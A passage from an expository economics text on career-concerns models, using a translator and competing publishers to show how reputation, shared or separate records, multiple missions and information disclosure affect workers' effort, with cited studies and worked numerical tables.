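The translator's effort is therefore 1/2 with one judge, 2/3 with two and 4/5 with four. Extra effort improves the book that all the judges read, so it raises every judge's opinion. With more judges, the market can attribute less of a good average opinion to luck.

In a remark that covers such a jury, Dewatripont and colleagues show that when productivity is normally distributed, the marginal incentive equals the variance of productivity multiplied by the Fisher information in the opinions. Fisher information measures how sharply the opinions can be used to distinguish slightly more effort from slightly less. For n independent normal opinions it is n/(nσθ² + σε²), which leads to the formula above. The result also holds when the judges use different scales and when their errors have any distribution, even if the errors are related to one another, as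 long as they are independent of productivity.

When jurors' errors are correlated, adding jurors can raise effort only so far. If the novel happened to suit the translator, all the jurors will tend to overrate the translator, and averaging their opinions doesn't remove that shared error. Suppose half of the noise variance comes from the book and half from the individual jurors. Effort is then 0.57 with two jurors and 0.62 with four, and it stays below 0.67 however many there are.

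A larger jury also makes the translator's future pay less predictable. In the same analysis, Dewatripont and colleagues show that the incentive equals the variance of the future fee divided by the variance of productivity. The variance of the fee is 0.8 with four independent jurors, compared with 0.5 with one, so a risk-averse translator might prefer the smaller jury.

These figures assume that one editor buys the book and the others only judge it, so efficient effort is 1. If all n clients use the work, efficient effort is higher. For example, if four publishers subscribe to a translator's report on new foreign fiction and each gains one unit from each unit of effort, efficient effort is 4. If only one future fee depends on the translator's reputation, effort is 4/5, a fifth of the efficient level. If all four subscribers will pay again according to reputation, the reward is four times as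 large and effort is 3.2. Reputation therefore brings effort much closer to the efficient level when the number of future fees grows with the number of people who benefit from the work.

### A separate job for each client

Now suppose the translator does a different book for each of n editors. The output for editor i is yᵢ = θ + aᵢ + εᵢ, and everyone in the trade can read all the books. Next year the translator will take a single staff job whose salary depends on overall reputation.

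The market again averages n readings of productivity, but extra effort on one book now improves only one of them. The new reputation is m plus

σθ²/(nσθ² + σε²)

times the sum of the surprises in the n books. The weight on each book is therefore 1/2 with one client, 1/3 with two and 1/5 with four.

The effect on total effort depends on how the disutility of effort adds up across books. If an hour of work is equally tiring whichever book it goes into, disutility is A²/2, where A is total effort. The translator then stops when A equals the weight on one book, so total effort falls as clients are added. If each book instead has its own disutility, aᵢ²/2, perhaps because boredom with one book doesn't carry over to another, the translator puts effort of 1/(n + 1) into every book. Total effort is then n/(n + 1), which rises towards 1 as clients are added.

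| Clients | Weight on each output | Total effort, cost depends on the total | Total effort, each job has its own cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 4/5 |

The last column gives too favorable a picture of effort. When each job has its own cost, efficient effort is 1 on every job, or n in total. When the cost depends on total effort, the efficient total is 1. In both cases, the translator supplies only 1/(n + 1) of the efficient amount, because each new client adds a job without adding a future fee.

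Most work lies somewhere between these extremes. Kaarbøe and Olsen (2004), in *Career Concerns, Monetary Incentives and Job Design*, study a worker with two tasks, such as a doctor who can treat more patients or spend longer with each. Their cost function is

½a² + ½b² + λab,

where a and b are the efforts on the two tasks and λ is between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 each task has its own cost, and as λ approaches 1 only total effort matters. Applied to the translator with two books, this function gives total effort of 2/(3(1 + λ)). Taking on a second client therefore raises total effort only if λ is below 1/3. Above that value, the second book takes more effort from the first than it receives through any extra work.

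When only total effort matters, the translator is also indifferent about how to divide it between books that editors can judge equally well. But if one book can be judged even slightly more clearly, the translator puts all effort into that book. Suppose the noise variance of the second book falls from 1 to 1/2, perhaps because a well-known earlier translation makes comparison easy. The weights become 1/4 on the first book and 1/2 on the second, so total effort rises from 1/3 to 1/2, and all of it goes to the second book.

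*Career Concerns and Asymmetric Missions* (Nikolova, 2004) shows when a worker with two additive tasks concentrates on one of them, and that more precise information can harm the employer by distorting effort. *Job Design and Incentives* (Balmaceda, 2011) summarises similar advice on job design from the theory of explicit incentives, which is that workers should have tasks whose performance measures are of similar quality.

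### Agencies with many missions

Government agencies often have several goals and few performance contracts, so officials there depend heavily on reputation for promotion or a job elsewhere. Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1998), in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II*, study these officials using a model with several tasks and find that pursuing multiple missions weakens the officials' incentives. They weaken further if the missions are "fuzzy", meaning that outsiders aren't sure which ones the agency pursues. Agencies with many missions consequently receive less autonomy.

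Dewatripont and colleagues also find that specialisation strengthens officials' incentives. The translator's figures show why this could happen. Suppose two officials each divide their time between two missions, and each official's cost depends on their total effort. Each supplies 1/3 in total, so together they supply 2/3. If each takes one mission instead, each supplies 1/2, and together they supply 1.

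Sharing responsibility for a result weakens the incentive in another way. If two translators of unknown productivity produce one book together, and its quality is the sum of their productivities, their efforts and luck, editors give output a weight of 1/3 instead of 1/2 when judging each translator, because they can't tell which of them deserves the credit. Kaarbøe and Olsen likewise find that joint responsibility for tasks weakens individual career incentives. They add that this can be an advantage when people with sole responsibility would work too hard.

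#### Why attention to one task can crowd out another

In an earlier lecture, *The Internal Organization of Government*, Tirole (1993) gives a further reason for officials to concentrate on a single mission. Building on joint work with Dewatripont, he argues that results on a task often reveal an official's talent only if the official pays attention to that task. Suppose a lawyer at the US Department of Justice tries to win as many cases as possible, whether or not they make economic sense. The economic merit of those cases then reveals little about the lawyer's ability. Future employers who understand this will ignore the cases' economic merit, so the lawyer has no reason to improve it.

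Tirole illustrates the argument with two tasks whose results are

x₁ = θe₁ + ε₁ and x₂ = θe₂ + ε₂,

where e₁ and e₂ are the efforts on each task and their total is fixed. Effort now multiplies productivity instead of adding to it. Let total effort be 1 and all the variances be 1. If the official puts everything into the first task, its result is θ + ε₁, a reading of productivity with noise variance 1. The second result is pure noise, which outsiders ignore, and the weight on the first is 1/2.

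If the official divides effort equally, outsiders can best judge productivity by adding the two results. The sum, θ + ε₁ + ε₂, has the same productivity term but twice the noise variance, so outsiders give it a weight of only 1/3. The reward for slightly more total effort falls in the same proportion. An official who spreads effort over two tasks therefore reveals less about their talent and has less reason to work.

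In Tirole's example, outsiders' expectations can support the official's choice to concentrate on either task or to divide effort equally. The equal division is unstable, however. As long as outsiders expect it, they give both results the same weight, so the official gains nothing by keeping the balance. Even a slight preference for one task then makes the official put all effort into it. Outsiders have to revise their expectations, and the equal division cannot last. If society needs both tasks, reputation alone is unlikely to ensure that both get done.

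Whether a balanced mission can last also depends on what counts as proof of ability. It can last if people recognise high ability mainly by success at both tasks. But if untalented officials always fail at both, a single success proves talent, so an official does best to concentrate on one task to make sure of succeeding at it.

#### When outsiders do not know the mission

A numerical example shows how a fuzzy mission weakens the incentive. Suppose half of all officials are talented, and every official concentrates on one of two tasks. On that task, talented officials succeed 80 per cent of the time and the others 20 per cent. The neglected task succeeds half the time, whether or not the official is talented.

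If outsiders know which task is the mission, they are 80 per cent sure the official is talented after a success and 20 per cent sure after a failure, a difference of 60 percentage points. If they instead think the two tasks are equally likely to be the mission, they are 80 per cent sure after two successes, 20 per cent sure after two failures, and 50 per cent sure after one of each. Success on the true mission then adds only 30 points, whatever happens on the other task. The official therefore has half as much reason to work, although all the effort still goes into one task.

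Tirole explains that outsiders in this position give neither full credit for a good performance nor full blame for a poor one. He reported that incentives were weaker with fuzzy missions in every example he and Dewatripont had developed by then. Dewatripont and colleagues later proved a related result for the case where productivity is exponentially distributed and multiplied by effort. In that case, the incentive is weaker if there is a fixed chance that the observed result is unrelated to the official's work and outsiders can't tell when it is.

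A law or a forceful leader can make the mission clearer. Tirole's examples include Gifford Pinchot, who from 1898 made managing forests, not just studying them, the mission of the US forestry service. Professional norms can do the same. Tirole notes that lawyers at the US Federal Trade Commission emphasise the legal side of a case, while economists there emphasise the economic side. Each group may be trying to impress future employers in its own profession. Part II also concludes that employing professionals gives an agency a sense of mission.

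Officials may not welcome this clarity. If today's salary is fixed and they don't know their own ability, a clear mission only makes them work harder to keep the reputation they already have. Tirole suspects that officials who know they are able would prefer a mission, because it lets them prove their ability. He suggests this difference may help explain why some agencies refuse new tasks when their staff don't yet know how good they are at them.

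#### Objections to narrow missions

Concentration also has drawbacks for the public. Tirole quotes the political scientist James Q. Wilson, who observed that agencies with a strong mission neglect whatever lies outside it, as when diplomats take little interest in the security of their embassies. Giving embassy security to a separate agency would help only if the two agencies could work together.

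Carrigan (2018), in *Clarity or collaboration*, gives coordination as the main reason for keeping missions in one organisation. After the Gulf oil spill and the collapse of the US housing market, policymakers reorganised the agencies responsible to sharpen their focus. In Carrigan's model, unclear priorities do cause harm, but a single organisation with competing missions can still do better than separate ones if the tasks behind those missions require coordination.

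Combining tasks may even increase effort. *Policy Unbundling and Special Interest Politics* (Le Bihan and Landa, 2015) compares a politician responsible for several policy areas with separate officials for each. In its career-concerns model, combining the areas can raise total effort when all of them are highly and about equally complex. The argument for focus is therefore strongest for tasks that compete for the same hours and don't depend on each other.

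### When every client will pay again

So far, the translator with several books has had only one future salary to gain, but a freelance translator more often hopes that every publisher will come back. Suppose n editors each buy one book this year and one next year, each job has its own cost, and each editor pays next year according to their own estimate of the translator's productivity. The results below for repeat clients are calculated from the normal updating rule and are not published findings.

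With separate records, each editor reads only the book they bought. One more unit of output raises that editor's estimate by 1/2 and doesn't change the other editors' estimates. Effort for each editor is therefore 1/2, regardless of how many editors there are.

With a shared record, every editor reads all n books. Each book now has a weight of only 1/(n + 1), because editors have more evidence to weigh it against. But a better book raises the translator's fee with all n editors, so the total reward is

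n × 1/(n + 1) = n/(n + 1).

So with two clients, each receives effort of 2/3, and with four, each receives 4/5. In general, sharing a record among n clients has the same effect on effort as dividing the noise variance by n.

| Clients | Effort per client, separate records | Effort per client, shared record | Standard deviation of next year's average fee, separate records | Standard deviation of next year's average fee, shared record |
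|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.89 |

With four clients, sharing the record raises the gain from effort from 0.375 to 0.48 per job, close to the maximum of 0.5. The last two columns show how much this hurts a translator who dislikes risk. Separate records spread the risk, because one editor's bad luck with a book doesn't affect the others. With a shared record, all the fees rise and fall together, so having more clients doesn't give this protection.

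If the cost of effort depends on total effort, the same figures apply to the total instead of to each client. A translator with four clients and separate records then supplies a total of 1/2, or 1/8 for each client. A shared record raises the total to 4/5, or 1/5 for each client. The efficient total is 1, so sharing still closes most of the gap.

The result for separate records also depends on the basic model's generous assumption that an editor pays for a translator's improved reputation because rivals would otherwise do so. But rivals who haven't read the book don't know that the translator has improved. An editor who has read it could offer little more than a stranger would and keep the rest of the benefit. If fees reflect only half of what editors learn, effort with separate records falls to 1/4. A shared record avoids this problem because every editor has the same evidence, so competition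 still makes them pay for an improved reputation.

In a longer career, sharing records can make the translator work too hard. Suppose four clients each buy one book a year for three years. With separate records, effort on each book is 0.83 in the first year and 0.33 in the second. With a shared record, it is 1.24 and then 0.44. First-year effort exceeds the efficient level because one more unit of output raises later fees from all four clients, by a total of 0.8 the next year and 0.44 the year after. Sharing still produces a larger total gain over the career, because the gain from extra effort in the second year is greater than the loss from excess effort in the first.

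### When a worker suits some clients better than others

A translator who is good at crime novels isn't necessarily good at poetry, so the worker has productivity θ₁ for one client and θ₂ for the other. Each has variance 1, and their correlation is ρ. When ρ = 1, the worker has a single productivity for both clients. When ρ = 0, success with one client gives no information about productivity for the other. When ρ is negative, qualities that suit one client tend to be a drawback for the other.

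Both clients will pay again, so with a shared record the translator cares about the sum of their two estimates. The sum θ₁ + θ₂ has variance 2(1 + ρ), and the noise in the two books together has variance 2. The weight on the combined surprise is therefore

2(1 + ρ)/(2(1 + ρ) + 2) = (1 + ρ)/(2 + ρ).

One more unit of effort on either book raises the combined surprise by 1, so the translator's effort on each book is also 1, compared with 1/2 if the records were separate.

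| Correlation ρ | Effect on the buyer's own estimate | Effect on the other client's estimate | Effort per client, shared record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| −0.5 | 0.47 | −0.13 | 0.33 |

Sharing records increases effort when ρ is positive, because a good book for one client also impresses the other, and reduces effort when ρ is negative. Suppose a publisher of legal texts believes that translators with a gift for lively prose are usually careless about exact terms. An excellent novel then lowers the translator's fee for legal work, and an excellent contract lowers the fee for novels. The translator therefore puts less effort into both, even though each publisher wants the best possible book. Working under two names would separate the records and restore effort to 1/2.

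Clients can learn more from a shared record even when it reduces effort. At ρ = −0.5, reading both books slightly reduces the variance of each publisher's error about the translator, from 0.50 to 0.47, but effort falls by a third. At ρ = 0.5, accuracy improves by the same amount and effort rises by a fifth.

Additional clients strengthen the positive case. If there are n clients and every pair has the same correlation ρ, effort with a shared record is

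(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/(2 + (n − 1)ρ).

With ρ = 0.5 this is 0.60 for two clients and 0.71 for four. Even a small positive correlation brings effort close to 1 if the translator has enough clients. Tirole states the underlying condition for officials, whose current performance motivates them only if it is informative about their ability in future tasks. Having many clients therefore gives a worker good incentives only if the clients need broadly similar skills.

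### Clients who come one after another

Some clients hire a worker only once. Suppose four editors take turns hiring the translator for one book each, and each editor can read all the earlier books. Productivity is again the same for everyone. This is Holmstrom's career model with a new client in each period, so effort declines for the reasons given in the previous section.

| Client | Effort received | Variance of the client's belief when hiring |
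|---|---|---|
| First | 1.08 | 1 |
| Second | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Third | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Fourth | 0 | 0.25 |

The first editor gets the most effort but knows least about the translator. By the last book, the translator supplies only the effort they would have made anyway, but the editor can judge their productivity with a typical error of 0.5 instead of 1. If fees adjust freely, early editors pay for the extra effort and late ones pay less, so neither group has an advantage on average. If a standard page rate fixes the fee, early editors gain from the extra effort. Late editors can use what they know to avoid a poor translator or offer a good one a more demanding book.

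Keeping records separate does far more harm when each client hires only once than when clients return. An editor who won't hire again cannot reward good work, and the next editor hasn't seen it, so the translator makes no effort for any client. Letting each new editor read just the most recent book helps a great deal. The first three clients then receive effort of 1/2 each, and the fourth still receives none. The total gain from effort is 1.125, almost the same as the 1.128 that the full record produces, because the translator spreads effort evenly over the first three clients instead of overworking for the first and neglecting the third. But the later editors know less about the translator. The variance of the fourth editor's belief is 0.50 after reading one book and 0.25 after reading all three.

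## What if the clients want different things?

So far, the translator's clients have agreed about what makes a good book, even when their books called for different skills. When clients disagree, a reputation that attracts one can put off another. An LSE Business Review article by four researchers gives the example of a salesperson known for adapting products to customers' wishes. Customers like this, but the developers who have to make the changes may not.

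Bar-Isaac and Deb (2013), in *(Good and Bad) Reputation for a Servant of Two Masters*, model a worker who serves two clients with opposite tastes. They find that reputation can help this worker if both clients see all the work, and can only do harm if each sees a different part of it. Their example is a manager who reports to a finance director and a marketing director, but a translator can face the same problem.

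### Two publishers with opposite tastes

Suppose a trade publisher and a university press jointly bring out a two-volume work every year, always with the same translator. The trade publisher wants lively prose and the press wants a literal version. A lively translator finds lively prose easy and literal work hard, while a literal translator finds the opposite. Either can also write in a compromise style with moderate effort.

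Unlike in the basic model, the translator knows their own type from the start. The publishers don't, and initially think the two types equally likely. There is no noise, so a publisher who reads a volume sees its style exactly.

For each volume, a publisher will pay 1 for its favourite style, m for the compromise and 0 for the opposite style, where m is between 0 and 1. The compromise costs the translator c, and the style that doesn't come naturally costs C, which is at least as large. The table uses m = 0.75, c = 0.3 and C = 0.8.

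| Style of one volume | Worth to trade publisher | Worth to university press | Cost to lively translator | Cost to literal translator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lively | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Compromise | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Literal | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |

Both publishers care about both volumes. At the start of each year, each publisher pays the translator the full amount it expects the two volumes to be worth to it. The translator's pay minus the cost of the work therefore equals the total gain to everyone.

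If the publishers hired the translator only once, the translator would write both volumes in their natural style. Each publisher would think it equally likely to receive two volumes worth 2 or two worth nothing, so each would pay 1. The translator would earn 2 at no cost. From here on, the work continues every year forever and δ = 0.9, so we can compare the translator's yearly gain with this 2.

### When both publishers read both volumes

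Suppose both publishers expect either type of translator to compromise. Each pays 0.75 per volume, for a total of 3 a year. The translator's cost is 0.6, which leaves 2.4. Because both types write the same way, the publishers never learn which one they have hired.

A lively translator who instead writes two lively volumes saves 0.6 this year, after the fees have been paid. But both publishers learn the translator's type and expect lively work from then on. The trade publisher pays 2 a year and the press pays nothing, so the translator gains 2 a year instead of 2.4. Losing 0.4 a year from next year onwards is equivalent to losing 0.9 × 0.4/(1 − 0.9) = 3.6 today, six times the 0.6 saved.

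In general, the translator keeps compromising if

−2c + δ(4m − 2c)/(1 − δ) ≥ 2δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to c ≤ δ(2m − 1). The example satisfies this condition, because c is 0.3 and the right-hand side is 0.45. Compromise is possible only if m is above ½, so that a compromise volume is worth more to the two publishers together than a volume that delights one of them and is useless to the other.

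The publishers might instead expect each translator to write in their natural style. This is also an equilibrium, whatever the costs, and it gives the translator 2 a year. So a shared view of the work makes compromise possible but doesn't guarantee it.

The translator can't gain by writing one lively volume and one literal one to please both publishers. The pair is worth 2, the same as two volumes in the translator's natural style, but costs 0.8 more to produce. The translator could instead cater to one publisher in one volume and compromise in the other. Both types can sustain this mixture if C + c ≤ δ(2m − 1), but the example doesn't meet this condition. Bar-Isaac and Deb show that whenever the mixture is possible, it gives the translator more than 2 a year, though full compromise would give even more. With shared observation, the translator therefore never does worse than in a single encounter.

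### When each publisher reads only one volume

Suppose the trade publisher reads only the first volume and the press reads only the second. Both still benefit from the whole work and pay for what they expect it to contain.

Compromise is no longer possible. A lively translator could make the first volume fully lively without extra effort. This would convince the trade publisher that the translator is the type it prefers, and the press would never know. Only a literal translator would then write a compromise first volume. Doing so would reveal their type, which they could do with less effort by writing a literal volume.

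Writing in one's natural style fails for a different reason. If the publishers expected it, a lively translator could write a lively first volume and a literal second one. Each publisher would believe it had found its favourite type and pay 2 a year from then on. The deception costs 0.8 once and brings in an extra 2 every later year, worth 18 today. Only a translator for whom the unnatural style cost at least 2δ/(1 − δ), here 18, would keep to the natural style.

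Each publisher therefore expects the translator to cater to the other. The trade publisher sees a lively first volume but assumes the second is literal, so it pays only 1. The press does the same in reverse. The translator earns 2 but loses 0.8 to the effort of writing in the unnatural style. That leaves 1.2 a year, well below the 2 they would gain from a single encounter.

The translator would be worse off if they stopped catering. If a lively translator wrote a lively second volume, the press would learn their type and pay nothing in future. The translator would save 0.8 each year but lose a fee of 1. Catering can therefore continue if C ≤ δ, which holds here because 0.8 is below 0.9. The translator would be better off if literal work were so hard that nobody expected them to attempt it.

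| What translators do | Yearly gain | Both publishers read everything | Each publisher reads one volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write in their natural style | 2 | Always possible | Requires C ≥ 18 |
| Compromise in both volumes | 2.4 | Requires c ≤ 0.45 | Impossible |
| Cater to each publisher in turn | 1.2 | Impossible | Requires C ≤ 0.9 |

### Why giving up a client can pay

A translator who can't let both publishers read everything may do better by giving up one of them. Suppose a lively translator publicly commits to taking fees only from the trade publisher. A literal translator would choose the press, so the choice reveals the translator's type. The trade publisher then has no reason to fear that the volume it doesn't read is literal, so it pays 2. The translator gains 2 a year from one client, compared with 1.2 from two.

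The advantage is smaller for a translator who has to choose before learning their own type. If they commit to the trade publisher and turn out to be literal, they have to write lively prose in the volume it reads. Bar-Isaac and Deb calculate that committing is worthwhile only if the probability of being lively is above 1/(1 + C), or 0.56 here. At a probability of 0.6, the translator expects 1.28 a year from the trade publisher alone. At even odds, they expect only 1.1 and should keep both clients.

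In the version published in 2014, Bar-Isaac and Deb say that focusing on one audience may be a second-best solution when shared observation is impossible. Dewatripont and colleagues recommended narrow missions because such missions make results more informative about talent. In Bar-Isaac and Deb's account, focus helps because it reassures clients about the parts of the work they can't check.

### How far the result depends on its assumptions

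#### Predictable behaviour

The results above assume that the translator plays a pure strategy, never choosing at random, and that behaviour depends only on the publishers' current beliefs. Equilibria of this kind don't always exist. With δ = 0.9 and separate observation, there is none if C lies between 0.9 and 18, because C is then too high for catering to last but too low to stop a translator from deceiving the press once. The conclusion that reputation harms the translator therefore doesn't apply in this large range of costs.

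Bar-Isaac and Deb prove that with separate observation and random choices, compromise can last for only a finite number of periods, and add that it disappears as the worker becomes very patient. In an earlier draft, *Reputation for a Servant of Two Masters* (2012), they made the stronger claim that compromise could never occur under separate observation, even with random choices. They have not worked out all the equilibria with random choices, which would require tracking how each publisher's beliefs change over time.

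#### Beliefs after a surprise

Compromise also depends on how publishers react to something they didn't expect. In the example, a single lively volume convinces them that the translator is lively. If they dismissed it as an experiment and kept expecting compromise, the translator would stop compromising, because that would save effort every year without reducing the fees.

A publisher who has become certain of the translator's type also never reconsiders, so one literal volume can fool the press forever. Bar-Isaac and Deb admit that this may seem unappealing in practice. In the draft, they report similar results when clients change their minds after seeing inconsistent behaviour, so that a deception has to continue. In the example, a translator would then have to pay 0.8 every year to keep earning the extra 2. They would still do so, but the cost needed to deter them would fall from 18 to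 1.8.

#### A career without an end

A known retirement date rules out compromise even when both publishers read everything. In the last year, every translator writes in their natural style, and fees total 2 whatever the publishers believe. Translators therefore have no reason to compromise the year before, or in any earlier year. This differs sharply from the basic career-concerns model, in which two periods are enough to motivate effort.

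Compromise can return for a while in a finite career if some translators always compromise, whatever the reward, because others may then imitate them. Bar-Isaac and Deb find that adding such committed types does not prevent reputation from doing harm under separate observation.

#### Exactly opposed clients who care about everything

The harm from catering depends on each publisher caring about the volume it doesn't read. Shareholders, for example, care about how a chief executive deals with a trade union even when they can't observe the talks. But a shopper usually cares only about the product they take home.

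Suppose each publisher pays only for the volume it reads. A translator who writes in their natural style now pleases one publisher and earns 1 a year. One who caters to both earns 2, or 1.2 after the 0.8 cost of catering. Catering is now useful because each client gets what it wants and no one else suffers. Two pen names helped the translator of novels and contracts in the previous section for a similar reason. Bar-Isaac and Deb report that with such payments, catering can also occur when both clients see everything, and can even be the best outcome. Compromise is still impossible when the clients observe separately.

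Bar-Isaac and Deb leave open the case of clients who agree on some things but not others, such as readers who all dislike mistakes but prefer different styles. They do consider clients who always read their own volume and sometimes the other one, and find that the outcome is a mixture of the two extreme cases.

### When a middling reputation is worth more, or less

In the compromise equilibrium, the translator does best when nobody knows their type, because becoming known as lively or literal reduces the yearly gain from 2.4 to 2. A middling reputation can also be valuable in a short career if the worker needs both clients at once. For example, if either director can veto a manager's promotion, a manager whom one director admires and the other distrusts won't be promoted. Bar-Isaac and Deb show in the draft how this can make compromise worthwhile even with two periods.

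In other markets, a middling reputation is the worst kind to have. *What is a good reputation?* (Bar-Isaac and Deb, 2014) examines career concerns when the reward for reputation can rise, fall and rise again. The draft derives the incentive in a model where, as in Holmstrom's, neither worker nor clients know θ. If R(ν) is the reward for having reputation ν, effort today satisfies

c′(a*) = w × the average slope of R over the reputations that might result,

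where w is again the weight on output and there is no discounting. In the basic model this slope is always 1, so effort is the same at every level of reputation. If rewards rise more and more steeply, workers with better reputations try harder. If the rewards level off, they try less.

Let θ now measure a translator's natural style on a scale where literal is −1 and lively is 1. Effort can push a book in either direction. Each publisher has an ideal at one end of the scale and will pay 1 minus the square of the distance between that ideal and the translator's reputation, or nothing if the result is negative. This simplifies the draft's example of a seller with two customers.

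A translator with a reputation of 0 appeals to neither publisher and earns nothing. The fee is 0.75 at a reputation of 0.5, rises to 1 at 1, and falls back to 0.75 at 1.5. The same fees apply on the literal side. If one book is unlikely to change a reputation much, a translator at 0.5 tries to seem livelier, one at 1.5 tones down their style, and one at −0.5 tries to seem more literal. If luck moves a reputation across zero, the translator's effort changes direction.

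Bar-Isaac and Deb compare this reversal to the history of Marlboro. Philip Morris first sold the cigarettes to women as "Mild as May", then switched to images of rugged men in the 1950s. The story illustrates how a brand might reverse direction, but a company could have many other reasons to change its advertising.

A new firm competing with an established rival faces a similar choice. If customers expect both products to be equally good, competition drives prices down. The new firm can earn more by seeming better than its rival, or by seeming somewhat worse and selling to people who care less about quality. A slight improvement in its reputation may therefore reduce its profit.

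### Artists, museums and galleries

In *The Art of Representation* (2016), Ertug, Yogev and colleagues, who described the salesperson, tested whether different audiences in the art world reward the same reputation. They followed 58,014 emerging artists who exhibited between 2001 and 2010 at 5,131 museums and 7,293 galleries. They expected museums to look mainly for artistic quality and galleries for work that would sell.

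They used winning any of 18 prestigious awards as a sign of a reputation for quality, and appearing on the cover of any of ten art magazines as a sign of commercial appeal. They then estimated how each affected an artist's odds of exhibiting in a later year (the chance of exhibiting divided by the chance of not exhibiting). They compared different years in the same artist's career, which removes the influence of lasting differences in talent but can't rule out that an artist's work improved and led to both an award and more exhibitions.

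| Sign of reputation | Change in odds of a museum exhibition | Change in odds of a gallery exhibition |
|---|---|---|
| Winning an award | About 170 times higher | No clear effect |
| Appearing on a magazine cover | About 6.7 times higher | About 4 times higher |

The figure of 170 is very imprecise. Award winners account for only about 35 of the 116,590 yearly observations in the museum analysis, and the standard error implies a 95 per cent range from about 5 to 6,000. In the fullest version of the analysis, an award multiplies the odds by about 11 for an artist with an average exhibition record, and the difference between its effects on museums and galleries is still statistically significant.

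The evidence for a separate commercial reputation is weaker. Magazine covers helped artists with both audiences, and the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant. Ertug and colleagues suggest that magazines also choose artists for the quality of their work, which would make covers a poor measure of commercial appeal.

Success with one audience could also reduce the value of a reputation with the other. At the 100 most visited museums, an award helped artists less if they had exhibited more often in galleries. Other museums showed no such effect, and the 100 leading galleries did not clearly penalise artists with magazine covers for having exhibited in museums. Ertug and colleagues attribute this to accountability. A major museum has to justify its choices to many funders, so it prefers artists with consistent records, while a gallery owner answers to few people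 besides buyers.

For artists without an award, however, gallery exhibitions raised the odds of a museum exhibition, even at the leading museums. Ertug and colleagues think that any exhibition record reassures museums about an unknown artist, and that mixed signals matter only for artists who already have a reputation.

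## Does telling clients more raise or lower effort?

Telling clients more can raise or lower effort. A translator works harder when more jurors judge the same book. When editors can also read the translator's other books, the translator gets less credit for each book and so has less reason to work hard on each one. The market learns more about the translator's productivity in both cases, so the difference depends on how the new information changes what editors infer from results that effort can influence, not on how much information they get.

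### The covariance condition

Dewatripont and colleagues derive a condition for effort that applies whatever clients see. Let y now stand for all the market's data about a worker, such as books, reviews and test scores. Let f(y|a) be the probability density of these data when effort is a, averaged over the possible levels of productivity and luck.

A little more effort makes some data more likely and other data less likely. The likelihood ratio, L(y), is the rate at which f(y|a) rises with effort, divided by f(y|a). If L(y) is 1, for example, raising effort by 0.01 makes y about 1 per cent more likely. Data are evidence of high effort if their ratio is positive and of low effort if it is negative.

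The worker's next fee is the productivity that clients expect after seeing y. To find what a little more effort does to the average fee, multiply the fee for each possible y by the change in that y's probability, and add up the results. The total is the average of the fee times L(y). Since the fee is itself the average productivity of workers with those data, this equals the average of θ times L(y). Probabilities always add up to 1, so L(y) averages zero, which makes the average product a covariance. Effort therefore satisfies

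c′(a*) = δ cov(θ, L(y)).

Workers try hard when the data that suggest high effort also tend to come from productive people. In the basic model, L(y) is the surprise in output divided by its variance, σθ² + σε². The covariance of the surprise with productivity is σθ², so the covariance of L(y) with productivity is σθ²/(σθ² + σε²), the usual weight on output.

Data that are informative about only effort or only productivity produce no incentive. Suppose editors see only a rough log of the hours a translator worked. The log depends on effort but is unrelated to productivity, so the covariance is zero. If they see only the translator's score on an old aptitude test, they learn about productivity, but effort can't change the score, so L(y) is always zero.

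### Why two equally informative signals can have opposite effects

Suppose editors see the book and one other signal. Let both variances and δ be 1 and let effort cost a²/2, so that effort is ½ when editors see only the book.

The extra signal might be the aptitude score, which equals θ plus an error with variance 1. After editors see it, the variance of their beliefs about productivity is only ½. Editors then give the book a weight of ½/(½ + 1) = 1/3, so effort falls to 1/3.

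Alternatively, editors might see a record of how promptly the author answered the translator's queries, which equals luck, ε, plus an error with variance 1. Once editors account for this record, the remaining noise in the book has variance ½, so they put a weight of 1/(1 + ½) = 2/3 on the book, and effort rises to 2/3.

| What editors see | Effort | Variance of their final belief about productivity |
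|---|---|---|
| The book | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The book and the aptitude score | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| The book and the author's replies | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Editors end up equally well informed about productivity whether they see the aptitude score or the author's replies, but effort is twice as high with the replies. The score gives editors separate evidence, so they rely less on the book, while the replies make the book itself better evidence.

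Dewatripont and colleagues prove a rule that covers both cases. Showing clients the extra signal raises effort if, for a book of given quality, a higher signal moves their estimate of productivity in the same direction as more effort moves the signal. Showing it lowers effort if the directions differ.

For a book of given quality, more effort means that talent and luck contributed less. More effort therefore goes with a lower aptitude score, but a higher score raises editors' estimate of the translator's productivity. Because these directions differ, showing editors the score lowers effort. More effort also goes with slower replies from the author, and slower replies raise editors' estimate by suggesting that the translator had less luck. These directions agree, so showing editors the reply times raises effort. Showing them a second juror's opinion also raises effort, because the opinion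 improves with effort and a better opinion raises their estimate. The rule requires some regularity in the distributions, which the normal distribution satisfies.

Some signals discourage work. Dewatripont and colleagues describe a worker whose effort, a, wears out a machine. The worker enjoys effort up to a level k, and the disutility of effort is (k − a)². The market doesn't see the worker's output. It sees only the machine's condition, θ − a + ε, where θ is talent and ε is noise. A machine in good condition suggests talent, so the worker puts in less effort to preserve it. If talent and noise both have variance 1, effort falls from k to k − ¼.

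Other signals have no effect on effort. If editors can already read the book, also showing them the log of hours changes nothing. They think they know how hard the translator worked, so they treat an unusually long log as a mistake in the log. Under a performance contract, an employer could use the log by paying for the hours it records. Information can therefore be useful in a contract without affecting career concerns.

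### When a pass is better than a mark

Schools and employers often report results more coarsely than they measure them. Dewatripont and colleagues give an example in which coarser reporting makes students work. A student's mark is θ + a, where θ is productivity and a is effort, and luck plays no part. Productivity is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 5, and the student doesn't know which. Effort is 1 if the student works and 0 otherwise. Working costs ½ (any cost between 1/3 and 2/3 would do), and the student's reward is the productivity that employers expect.

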